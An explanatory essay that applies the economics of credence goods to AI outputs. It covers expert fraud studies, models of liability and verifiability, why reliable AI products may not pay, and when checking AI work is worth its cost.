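# AI outputs as credence goods, and which markets automation will reach

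## What is a credence good, and how do markets for experts fail?

A credence good is a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot reliably judge even after using it. Medical treatment and car repair are the standard examples. When the patient recovers or the car starts, the customer still cannot tell whether a cheaper remedy would have worked as well. Economists have studied such goods since the 1970s, mostly to find out when human experts cheat and what stops them. Much of the work that people give to AI systems has the same property. A legal memo, a diagnosis or a piece of software can be wrong without looking wrong, and the person who asked for it often lacks the knowledge to find out.

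The term completes a classification that the economist Phillip Nelson began in 1970. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes they can try on, before they pay for it, but can judge an experience good, such as a bottle of wine, only by using it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, with repair services as a typical case. One purchase can fit all three categories. A dental patient knows the price of a filling beforehand and finds out afterwards whether it hurts, but may never learn whether the tooth needed it.

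The term has since acquired two meanings, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) distinguish in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. In the first, buyers do not know what they need, but they do notice the benefit of what they get. In the second, buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with organic vegetables, tuna from dolphin-friendly boats, or low-emission electricity. The theory below rests on the first meaning, but AI work can fall under either. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to have an operation fits the first, because they do not know what they need. Someone who asks for a translation into a language they cannot read fits the second, because they know what they want but cannot tell whether the result is good.

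### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses a car with a faulty cooler to distinguish three kinds of mistreatment. In undertreatment, the car needs a new cooler but the mechanic replaces only the gasket, so the leak returns after a few days and the owner has paid without getting the problem fixed. In overtreatment, a new gasket would have been enough but the mechanic installs a new cooler. The car runs, but the owner gets almost nothing for the extra expense. In overcharging, the mechanic replaces the gasket, as the car needed, but bills the owner for a new cooler.

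Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources. At first, overcharging only moves money from the customer to the mechanic, but it does damage later, when wary customers put off repairs, collect several opinions or stay away altogether.

Two possible faults and two possible repairs make four combinations, and the car works in three of them. The owner learns something definite only in the fourth, when a big fault gets a small repair. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that brake shoes changed too early work just as well as brake shoes changed on time. A bad outcome can also mislead. In another of Emons's examples, a wisdom tooth may start to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. The standard theory leaves out misleading bad outcomes and assumes that undertreatment is discovered. That assumption is reasonable for a car that won't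 start, but less so for a contract, which can lack an important clause for years before anyone needs it.

### The Dulleck–Kerschbamer model

By the early 2000s, theorists had built a number of models of expert markets, with conflicting results that ranged from sellers cheating everybody to sellers cheating nobody. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) showed that most of the disagreement resulted from a few assumptions.

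In their model, each customer has either a small problem or a big one, and knows the odds of each but not which one they have. A cheap treatment fixes only the small problem, and an expensive treatment fixes both. Sellers post a price for each treatment. The customer looks at the prices and either picks a seller or stays out of the market. The seller then diagnoses the problem without error, treats it and sends the bill.

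Four assumptions do the work:

- **Homogeneity.** All customers face the same odds of a big problem and put the same value on a solution.
- **Commitment.** A customer who has heard the diagnosis stays with that seller. This is reasonable where a second diagnosis would mean taking the transmission apart again.
- **Liability.** The seller must solve the problem. (Lawyers use the word for a duty to pay for harm, which is a different thing.)
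- **Verifiability.** The customer can confirm which treatment the seller delivered, though not whether it was necessary. A mechanic who leaves the old part in the boot of the car goes some way towards this.

If homogeneity and commitment hold, either liability or verifiability is enough to remove mistreatment at no cost. Nobody has to inspect anything, because the posted prices leave experts no reason to mistreat customers.

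Under verifiability, the seller cannot overcharge by billing for work not done, but can still choose the wrong treatment. A selfish seller will always choose the treatment with the larger markup, meaning the price minus the seller's cost. Customers in the model know those costs, so they can work out from the two prices which treatment the seller will choose. If the markups are equal, the seller has no reason to prefer either treatment, and the model assumes that an indifferent seller is honest. Customers value honest treatment most, so sellers with equal markups win the business. Garages that charge one hourly rate for every job come fairly close to equal markups.

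Under liability, the seller must fix the problem, but the customer cannot see how. The seller can fit a gasket and bill for a cooler, so fitting an unnecessary cooler would waste the seller's own money. Every customer therefore gets the right treatment and pays the higher of the two prices. Customers foresee this and compare sellers by the higher price alone, which in effect becomes a uniform price for any problem. As with an insurance premium, customers with small problems subsidise the rest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's example is the American health maintenance organisation, which treats its members for a fixed fee.

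### The market in numbers

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) gives a numerical example of a competitive market, with its main parameters taken from the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. Four sellers compete for four buyers. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and the expensive one 6, and half of all problems are big. Prices are whole numbers. A buyer who stays out of the market receives 1.6, and a seller without customers receives nothing.

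Suppose there is neither liability nor verifiability. A selfish seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges everyone the high price, *p*. Half the buyers have their problem solved and half do not, but all of them pay, so a buyer can expect

0.5 × 10 − *p* = 5 − *p*.

That beats 1.6 only if *p* is 3.4 or less, so the highest whole-number price buyers will accept is 3. At that price the seller makes 1 on each customer, and nobody undercuts because a price of 2 would leave no profit. Every seller therefore charges 3, every buyer with a big problem gets undertreatment, and the average buyer earns 2. A seller who treated people properly could not stay in business, because proper treatment costs 4 on average (half of 2 plus half of 6) and buyers who expect to be cheated will not pay more than 3.

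Under verifiability, sellers compete down to prices of 3 and 7, a markup of 1 on each treatment. The buyer's problem is certain to be solved, at an average price of 5, so the buyer earns 10 − 5 = 5. A rival could not attract buyers by favouring one treatment, because a buyer would earn only 3 if the rival favoured the expensive treatment at a price of 7, and 2 if it favoured the cheap one at a price of 3.

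Under liability, only the higher price matters. The seller's average cost is 4, so the lowest profitable whole-number price is 5. The buyer again earns 10 − 5 = 5.

| Rule | Price | What the seller does | Buyer earns | Seller earns | Total for all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Undertreats big problems, overcharges | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | 3 (cheap), 7 (expensive) | Treats and bills honestly | 5 | 1 | 24 |
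| Liability | 5 | Treats correctly, bills everyone at the high price | 5 | 1 | 24 |

Either rule doubles the total, and buyers get the whole gain. Sellers earn 1 in every case, so in a market like this they have no particular reason to ask for either rule.

The exact prices depend on the set-up. In the original experiment, a seller who does not trade also receives 1.6. Dulleck and colleagues derive an equilibrium for that case in which sellers randomise, posting the prices in the table roughly 84% of the time. They also solve the case where each buyer faces a single seller. Without rules, that market collapses because the most a buyer will pay leaves the seller with less than 1.6. The price rises to 8 with liability, and to 6 and 10 with verifiability. Competition therefore determines who gets the surplus and can keep a bad market open, but it does not stop the undertreatment.

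Other assumptions also affect the outcome. If customers under a liability rule can cheaply take a diagnosis elsewhere, a rival can attract those with small problems by offering only the small repair at a lower price. Sellers then specialise, and customers pay for diagnosis twice. If customers differ in their odds of a big problem, a seller with market power may diagnose the low-risk ones honestly and sell the high-risk ones the expensive treatment whether or not they need it.

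Liability and verifiability are also harder to achieve than the model might suggest. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in their survey *The Economics of Credence Goods*, observe that a liability rule needs an outcome that a court can establish, and no court can establish whether a headache has gone. A repaired car may break down weeks later for an unrelated reason. Verifiability is difficult because a mechanic may hand over a worn part from somebody else's car, and a patient cannot tell what is in an infusion. In laboratory experiments with human subjects, liability worked about as well as the theory predicts, but verifiability hardly worked at all.

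### How often do human experts cheat?

An AI system that takes over expert work competes with experts as they actually behave. The best evidence of their behavior comes from researchers who sent undercover customers to real businesses with a problem the researchers already knew the right answer to.

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one trained test patient to 180 dentists in 2016, chosen at random from the 865 in the canton of Zurich. He had a superficial lesion in the enamel between two teeth. Swiss guidelines recommend good brushing and another look in a year for such a lesion, and four reference dentists independently agreed that he needed no treatment. He brought the same x-ray to every visit and asked for a diagnosis, a recommendation and, if the dentist proposed treatment, a cost estimate.

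Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs (about $550). Each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they chose at least 13 different teeth to fill.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer count all these recommendations as fraud, which is probably too strong. The study recorded what dentists proposed, not what they would have drilled, and some may have misread the x-ray. Still, the reference dentists thought the case left hardly any room for error, and an over-cautious dentist would presumably have proposed treating the tooth with the lesion. Money seems to play some part, since dentists with more free time were more likely to recommend needless treatment. The likelihood was more than a percentage point lower for each extra working day until a dentist's next free appointment. The number of other dentists nearby made no significant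 difference, and neither did the patient mentioning that he had sent his x-ray to an online service for another opinion.

Honest mistakes are a less likely explanation in taxi rides, because a driver who knows the city is unlikely to misjudge the route. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) sent undercover passengers on 348 rides over 16 routes in Athens. Passengers travelled in groups of three, taking separate taxis from the same stand to the same destination a minute or two apart. The first gave the address in Greek. The second added, also in Greek, that he did not know the city. The third said the same as the second, but in English, which suggested that he did not know the Greek tariff rules either. Hidden GPS loggers recorded each route, so the researchers could distinguish detours (overtreatment) from fares that were too high for the route driven (overcharging).

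*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that drivers took both kinds of stranger on detours about twice as long as the locals'. Overcharging depended instead on passengers' knowledge of the tariff. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that drivers overcharged 23% of the foreigners and 6% of the Greek speakers. Overcharging added about a quarter to the price, while the detours typically cost less than a euro. Contrary to the theory of the selfish seller, 77% of the foreigners paid the correct fare, even though the drivers kept whatever they took and had almost no chance of meeting the passenger again.

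Sellers also cheat more when someone other than the customer is paying. In a second taxi experiment, described in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter had some passengers mention that their employer would reimburse the fare. Drivers cheated those passengers more. Computer repair shops in Austria also cheated more when they heard that an insurer would cover the bill. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, who reviewed that experiment, the shops mostly inflated their working hours and sometimes replaced parts that were fine. A later experiment found similar fraud in Germany.

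For car repair the figures are higher and harder to interpret. An old estimate by the US Department of Transportation, which the literature mostly repeats at second hand, is that more than half of all repairs are unnecessary. Henry Schneider's undercover visits to garages found a similar share, along with a good deal of undertreatment. But Schneider conceded that incompetence might account for some of this, as Balafoutas and colleagues note in the 2011 working paper of their taxi study. Incompetence costs the customer as much as fraud does, but it needs a different remedy, because equal markups do not help a mechanic who cannot find the fault. Schneider's study is also one of the few to measure undertreatment in the field. Taxi studies offer little chance to observe it, because taxis nearly always reach their destination. Gottschalk and colleagues ruled out a test of undertreatment on ethical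 grounds, since it would have meant leaving a patient without necessary care during the study.

There is no single human failure rate to compare AI with. The rates range from one in seventeen, for experts serving Greek-speaking passengers, to as high as 95%, for insurance agents recommending policies in an Indian audit study cited by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer.

The customer's knowledge explains some of this spread, and so, at least in some trades, does the prospect of repeat business. Schneider found that posing as a likely repeat customer made no difference. But Rasch and Waibel, using the German automobile association's garage tests, found more overcharging where a garage had little concern for its reputation or was in financial trouble, and less where competition was stronger. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that California drivers were 30% more likely to return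 to a vehicle emission inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. This gives firms a strong incentive to pass cars, including ones that ought to fail.

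## When can a buyer not judge an AI's work?

A customer's knowledge affects how often human experts cheat. Whether a piece of AI work is a credence good also depends on what the buyer knows, as well as on the task. Suppose a chatbot drafts a lease. The draft is an experience good for a property lawyer, who can read it and find the clause that a court would refuse to enforce. For a tenant, who may live under the same clause for years without learning that it was void, the draft is a credence good.

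Tenants miss unenforceable clauses, at least in leases that people drafted. In *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, Furth-Matzkin (2019) asked tenants in Massachusetts to imagine renting a flat in Boston, gave them a lease to read and sign, and then described a problem with the flat. Tenants whose lease contained an unenforceable clause were about eight times as likely to accept costs that the law puts on the landlord as tenants whose clause was enforceable. They were also less likely to look for information online. Looking did not undo the effect, although accurate information about their rights reduced it. In an earlier sample, Furth-Matzkin found at least one unenforceable clause in 73% of leases. *Leases as Forms*, which covers about 170,000 leases from eviction cases in Philadelphia, also finds that such clauses are very common.

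### What makes the work hard to judge

Whether a buyer can judge an AI's work depends largely on whether the work can be tested. Anyone can run a program to see whether it sorts a list, but there is no similar test for a lease. According to a LegalBenchmarks.ai report excerpted in beSpacific's *Benchmarking Humans and AI in Contract Drafting*, there is rarely one correct draft, but lawyers share unspoken standards for a sound one. Only someone who knows those standards can use them in place of a test. The benchmark applied them to 30 real drafting tasks. According to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), human lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, and the best of 13 AI tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 73.3% of the time. Newer models may well do better. A client who cannot tell a good draft from a bad one has the same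 difficulty judging a lawyer's draft.

Feedback can also come too late to help the buyer. A traveler discovers a wrong train time the same day, but a bad clause in a lease may not matter until there is a dispute. By then the tenant has already relied on it, and the vendor has probably replaced the model, so the tenant has learned about a product that is no longer on sale.

Even prompt feedback does little to help a buyer judge an AI's work if the outcome does not show what caused it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI on their own legal problems. About 22% of the posts concerned housing, and in 77% the AI had drafted a document. In one case, a landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a letter that cited relevant law in a lawyer's style. The waiver showed that the letter had worked, but not that it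 was legally correct, because a confident letter that misstated the law might have worked just as well.

The remaining safeguard is the buyer's own expertise, but Owens and colleagues point out that these people turned to a chatbot because they lacked the knowledge needed to judge legal advice. They can judge only whether the advice looks professional, specific and reassuring. Only 17.3% of the posts mentioned an independent check, such as asking a professional or a second AI model, although some people may have checked without saying so. In about a fifth of the cases, the user asked Reddit to assess the advice while the answer could still affect what they did. Posts in legal forums drew only 2.5 replies on average, about two thirds of which discussed the substance of the case. Posts in technology forums drew an average of 38.4 replies, but only about one in nine was substantive.

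Lay people may even prefer an AI's work to a professional's. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers, even though the model's advice was harder to read. Willingness to act is a poor guide to the quality of advice, though the model's advice was not necessarily worse.

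Expertise helps buyers judge an AI's work, but experts still miss errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which AI models rate teaching videos. When the researchers planted errors in the AI's judgments, experts caught 44% of them and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgments. They caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, perhaps because omissions are harder to notice. So a draft may be partly a credence good even for the property lawyer, especially if it is missing a clause.

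### Can people learn to judge an algorithm by using it?

Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) studied this question in an experiment with 1,263 people in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, which they revised in 2025 as *Advised by an Algorithm*. In each of 16 rounds, participants saw a new image with between 942 and 3,084 dots and had 60 seconds, too little time to count them. They guessed the number, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. They earned more the closer their guesses were to the true number.

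The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas and scaled the result up to the whole image. But it sampled only the edges, where the dots were sparser, so its estimates were much too low. One group of participants got no further help. Another got an explanation of the method, with the sampled areas marked on the image. A third learned the true number after each round, and a fourth got both.

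Without help, people on average moved towards the algorithm's estimate in all 16 rounds and showed no sign of learning that it was too low. According to their comments at the end, a few did notice, but one thought that the algorithm was overestimating. Biermann and colleagues concluded that people could not judge the algorithm's quality and that its advice therefore had traits of a credence good.

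Explanation and feedback both made people follow the algorithm less, but the explanation made their second guesses less accurate, while feedback made them more accurate. Second guesses missed the true number by an average factor of about 2.5 with neither, 3.5 with the explanation, 1.6 with feedback and 2.2 with both. (These are geometric averages, and some guesses at or near zero inflate them.) The explanation apparently helped people see that something was wrong with the estimate but didn't give them a better one.

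In the 2025 version, Biermann and colleagues say only that explanation does not help and possibly hurts, because the harm shrinks if one leaves out guesses below 100. They also moved the argument about credence goods to an appendix. This caution is reasonable. In the group without help, the algorithm was closer to the truth than people's own first guesses in 14 of the 16 rounds, so following it was often sensible. Feedback also gave people the previous answer as a starting point, which could improve their next guess even if they had learned nothing about the algorithm.

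Another 302 participants provide better evidence that people can learn. They received both the explanation and the true answers. Half of their images had evenly spread dots, for which the algorithm was accurate, and they followed it more closely on those. For people with that much information, the advice was closer to an experience good, but few buyers of AI work are so well informed. Nobody tells a tenant after each lease which clauses were valid, and Biermann and colleagues note that some decisions occur only once or have unclear consequences. They add that the EU's 2021 proposal for an AI Act discussed training and explanation as aids to human oversight but did not mention feedback.

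### Where the comparison with doctors and mechanics fails

The usual theory is about sellers who know better than their customers. An AI vendor knows more than a tenant about its product, but it may not know that a clause in the tenant's lease is void. Biermann and colleagues say that in many settings developers cannot foresee every input. The right prices can prevent deliberate mistreatment, but they cannot make a vendor correct an error it does not know about. At best they can reward it for making fewer errors.

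The seller's motive usually differs too. A mechanic may earn more by fitting a new cooler when a gasket would do. A vendor that charges a flat subscription earns nothing extra from a longer answer and has to pay for the computing, so it is more likely to be tempted to do too little. The exception is billing by the token (a word or piece of a word). *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that vendors who bill this way have a significant incentive to exploit what their customers cannot see.

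Finally, AI vendors mostly sell everyone the same product, whereas a mechanic can treat each customer differently, and taxi drivers in Athens singled out strangers to the city for detours. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) note in *AI as a Credence Good* that an AI platform may not tailor its treatment to the individual as a doctor or mechanic does. The tenant can therefore use the same model as the lawyer, even if the lawyer knows better what to ask. Every buyer gets the model's flaws, but each can also learn from tests that others run. Customers of a garage can learn little about how it will treat them from how it treats a fellow mechanic.

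Such a test measures only average reliability, however. A tenant who reads that a tool produces reliable drafts 73% of the time still does not know whether their own lease is among the other 27%. Published tests can make a product's average reliability something like a search good, but each answer remains a credence good.

### Why a more reliable product may not pay

Published tests encourage firms to offer reliable products only if enough buyers understand the tests. Zhang and colleagues work this out for a market with two AI firms. Each firm chooses whether to offer a reliable or an unreliable product, and then the two compete on price. The reliable product makes fewer errors, which is worth *v* to each user, but it is slower, which users count as a loss of *ℓ*. It also costs *c* more per user to run and has a fixed development cost.

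A firm with a reliable product can pay for certification, such as an outside audit or a standardised test report. The certificate is always truthful, but only a share *λ* of users understand it. The firm can raise this share by spending more on certification. The remaining users benefit from the reliability later but give it no weight when they choose. On average, then, users see an advantage of

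Δ = *λv* − *ℓ*.

Users also prefer one firm or the other for unrelated reasons, such as a familiar interface, and *t* measures how strong these preferences are. If both products are unreliable, the firms split the market and earn *t*/2 each. If only one is reliable, its maker earns, before fixed costs and the cost of certification,

(3*t* + Δ − *c*)² / 18*t*.

If *t* = 1, *v* = 1, *c* = 0.2 and *ℓ* = 0.1, two unreliable firms earn 0.5 each. If 30% of users understand certification, Δ is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the reliable firm earns (3 + 0.2 − 0.2)² / 18 = 0.5, the same as if it had stayed unreliable. If all users understand it, Δ is 0.9 and the reliable firm earns 3.7² / 18 = 0.76.

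| Users who understand certification | Price of reliable product | Price of unreliable product | Reliable firm's market share | Reliable firm earns | Unreliable firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.10 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All | 1.43 | 0.77 | 62% | 0.76 | 0.29 |

Reliability breaks even when *λv* = *c* + *ℓ*, which here happens when 30% of users understand the certificate. The firm needs a larger share to recover its fixed costs as well.

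Society would gain from a reliable product much sooner. Each user gains *v* − *ℓ* − *c* = 0.7, after the product's extra running cost, whether or not they understood the certificate. At 30%, half of all users choose it, so the total gain is 0.35. If the product costs 0.2 to develop, it is well worth developing, but neither firm will do so. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. They blame it on users' limited understanding, but with these numbers that is only part of the cause. If everyone understood certification, the first firm to become reliable would gain 0.26 while society gained about 0.42, so the firm still wouldn't develop the product at a fixed cost of 0.3. Some of the benefit goes to users instead, partly because the rival cuts its price.

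Buyers can also be unable to tell which human experts are more skilled. In the experiment in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024), some experts could use more information than others in their diagnoses, but consumers never learned which ones, so the more skilled experts could not profit from their ability.

A regulator could ban the unreliable product instead of relying on certificates. Both firms would then have to pay the fixed cost, so with these numbers a ban benefits society only if that cost is below 0.35 per firm. Zhang and colleagues favour such standards where errors do serious harm and are hard for almost every user to detect. Elsewhere, a ban would also take a fast, cheap tool away from people who can easily check its work or would lose little from its errors.

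In the model, firms choose their quality once, and reputation plays no role. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that reputations form slowly when users cannot recognise errors. Their argument is convincing for tenants but less so for the whole market, because the same AI product may also serve programmers, who can test some of its work at once and tell others what they found. However, a product's reputation for writing good code may be weak evidence that it writes good leases.

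The model's users also draw no conclusions from prices. At 30%, the reliable product costs a fifth more than its rival, and a thoughtful buyer might infer that it is more reliable. And since every user buys from one of the two firms, nobody gives up on AI out of distrust, as wary customers do with garages. Adding either reaction could make reliability more profitable than it is in the model. In many organisations, though, one person buys the AI system, another uses it, and someone else bears the consequences of its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues mention this complication but leave it out of their equations, and it would probably make reliability less profitable.

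## When does it pay to delegate work that has to be checked?

People who cannot see at a glance whether an AI's work is right can check it or pay someone else to, but sometimes the check costs more than it is worth. A small model with invented numbers shows when this happens.

### A decision rule

Suppose a user can give a job to an AI or to a human. The AI gets it right with probability *q*. Correct work is worth *v*, and an error that nobody notices costs *L*. Checking the AI's work costs *k* and catches an error with probability *d*. If the check catches an error, the job goes to the human, whose work is worth *U* on average after deducting the fee and the cost of the human's mistakes. The AI costs nothing, and checks never reject correct work.

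Without a check, the user can expect

*qv* − (1 − *q*)*L*.

With a check, the user can expect

*qv* − *k* + (1 − *q*)[*dU* − (1 − *d*)*L*].

The check therefore pays if

*k* < (1 − *q*)*d*(*U* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the chance of catching an error multiplied by the gain from catching it. A user who catches an error avoids the loss *L* and gets the human's work instead.

Let *v* = 100, *L* = 400, *k* = 20 and *d* = 0.8. The human charges 50 and is right 95% of the time, so *U* = 95 − 20 − 50 = 25. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a check is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 425 = 34, which is more than the 20 it costs. Once the AI is right more than about 94% of the time, a check is worth less than 20 and the user stops checking.

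| AI is right | Worth unchecked | Worth checked | Best choice | Wrong results in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −100 | 16 | Human (25) | 5% |
| 80% | 0 | 48 | AI, checked | 4.8% |
| 90% | 50 | 64 | AI, checked | 2.4% |
| 94% | 70 | 70.4 | AI, checked | 1.4% |
| 95% | 75 | 72 | AI, unchecked | 5% |
| 97% | 85 | 75 | AI, unchecked | 3% |
| 99% | 95 | 78 | AI, unchecked | 1% |

When the AI improves from 94% to 95%, the user stops checking and wrong results more than triple, although stopping was not a mistake. Even at 97%, 3% of results are wrong, compared with 2.4% when the AI was right 90% of the time and the user still checked (2% from errors that the check missed and 0.4% from the human's own errors). The AI has to be right about 98.6% of the time before errors are as rare as they were at 94%.

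Factories have used a rule like this for decades. The quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming proposed it in 1986. Under the formula on Michel Baudin's blog (2017), a factory inspects every part if the share of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Otherwise it inspects none. Deming's rule assumes that the factory also tests the finished product and that a defective part always makes the product fail, according to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, whereas a lease gets no final test.

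The cost of the check determines when the user starts delegating as well as when the checking stops:

| Cost of a check | Human does the job | AI does it, with a check | AI does it, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI right less than 54% of the time | 54% to 99.4% | Above 99.4% |
| 20 | Less than 66% | 66% to 94% | Above 94% |
| 40 | Less than 78% | 78% to 88% | Above 88% |
| 51 or more | Less than 85% | Never | Above 85% |

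When checking costs little, a user can benefit from delegating to even a fairly poor AI and checking its work, and checking remains worthwhile until the AI is almost perfect. If a check costs about as much as a human charges for the whole job, the user does better either to avoid the AI or to trust it without checking. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives the same result for readers of scientific papers: if checking a paper takes more than a certain amount of effort, they do best either to ignore it or to trust it.

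A real user can also check more or less thoroughly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who chooses how long to look for errors. In one example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to fix, but the worker loses ten hours if it slips through. The worker should spend about 12 minutes checking each draft if 10% of drafts are wrong, and less than a minute if 1% are. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. Finding errors faster lowers that share in this model. A better AI saves time, but it lowers the share only once it is so good that the worker stops checking.

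### What checks cost and what they catch

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, is one of the rare studies that measure the cost of checking. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, or $361 and $86 at typical wages. The reviewers were graders comparing several versions of the same work, so a user who has only the AI's version may need longer.

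GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the experts. But if an expert reviews each result and redoes the task whenever the human version was better, the work goes only 1.12 times faster, or 1.39 times if the expert lets the model try repeatedly. Newer models' work needs redoing less often, but an expert still has to review it. Lijo calculates that even a perfect model with GPT-5's speed could make this workflow at most 3.6 times faster. Only people who skip the review can get the rest of the 90-fold gain. Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the damage from catastrophic mistakes, which is the main reason to review the work.

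The assumption that checks catch 80% of errors is probably generous. Experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught only 44%. At that rate, a check in the example would be worth 18.7 when the AI is right 90% of the time, which is less than it costs. False alarms also send good work to the human, at a cost of 75 each time. Even if checks caught 80% of errors, the experts' false-alarm rate of 10% would cut the gain from checking an AI that is right 90% of the time from 14 to about 7.

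People also become less vigilant when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that annotators missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one condition, where 10% of the images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes with no visible sign. They fixed 12 of 24 such mistakes right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small. Participants were often highly confident after missing a mistake, and seeing the results of earlier rounds did not correct this. If *d* falls as *q* rises, a check loses value both because there are fewer errors to find and because the user finds a smaller share of them, so a rational user will stop checking sooner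 than the example suggests.

### When the user misjudges the AI

Users rarely know how often an AI is right. If an AI is right 90% of the time but the user believes the figure is 97%, the user skips the check and earns 50 per job instead of 64, and 10% of the results are wrong instead of 2.4%. The opposite mistake costs less. A user who thinks a 97% AI is right only 90% of the time pays for needless checks and earns 75 per job instead of 85.

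Lijo tested how too much trust affects a Claude model reviewing short financial briefs written by another AI. Each brief contained nine figures, of which at most one was wrong. Lijo told the reviewer in the prompt that looking up a figure took 3 minutes and that an error reaching the client would waste 10 hours. When 30% of the briefs contained an error and the reviewer knew this, no errors got through. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the prompt's time estimates, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% rate as unverified did not help.

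When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it nearly always checked either everything or nothing, as in Deming's rule. It switched between the two close to the point where the prompt's prices made checking worthwhile. However, the reviewer was a single model following the prices it was given, so the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

A user can estimate *q* only by checking. To be 95% confident that the AI in the example is wrong less than 5.9% of the time, the rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile, the user must thoroughly check about 50 jobs and find no errors. Few tenants will ever see 50 leases, and an AI that is right 97% of the time would pass this test only about one time in five. In the example with the ten-hour errors, the user would need 352 drafts without an error.

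### When someone else bears the loss

Now suppose the user knows *q* but a client bears the whole cost of any unnoticed error, whether the AI or the human made it, so the human's work is now worth 45 to the user. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a check is worth only 0.1 × 0.8 × 45 = 3.6 to the user, who therefore skips it and earns 90. The client loses 40 on average, which leaves a combined 50, compared with 64 if the user had checked.

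The user would even choose an AI that is right half the time over the human, earning 50 instead of 45, while the average client would lose 200. Real clients would presumably notice the errors before long and leave or sue. They are less likely to notice if errors are rare or look like bad luck.

Delay has a similar effect, even when the user bears the loss. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a loss ten years from now counts for about half as much as the same loss today. In the example, this reduction is just enough to stop the user from checking an AI that is right 90% of the time.

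Inside an organisation, the user may be an employee whose mistakes mostly hurt the employer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this case and find abrupt switches between working by hand, delegating with checks and delegating without them. A better AI can leave the employer worse off, because employees who are poor at checking start to delegate work that they used to do well themselves. This can happen even if the employees are rational. If they overestimate the AI, more of them delegate in this harmful way.

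Huang and colleagues show how to fit their model using data from one clinician who read the same 38 cases with and without AI. The clinician was fully correct on 17 cases without the AI and 15 with it, but took about a third less time with its help. The AI by itself got 14 right. A difference of two cases is too small to prove anything, and they do not present the example as a test of the model. But an employee might accept a small loss of quality to save that much time, even though their employer might not.

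### Catalini, Hui and Wu's two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They give every task two costs. The cost to automate it is

complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge),

which falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost to verify it, by which they mean finding out whether the result is right, is

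expert's wage × delay before the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience.

Feedback takes milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. More experience makes an expert faster, but if wages rise faster than experience, having the best experts check a task costs the most.

Firms automate a task if doing so costs less than a human's wage. They can afford to check it if the cost to verify is below a budget, which represents the most they would pay for safety. This divides work into four zones:

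| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that humans can afford to check. They expect it to widen because computing power can grow almost without limit, while human time and experience cannot. They acknowledge that the gap is only a rough measure of danger, and treat the real source of risk as the size of the runaway risk zone, which contains the tasks that AI can do cheaply but humans can't afford to check. For example, if AI can do six tasks out of ten and humans can check six, but only three tasks are in both groups, the gap is zero even though three tasks are in the runaway risk zone.

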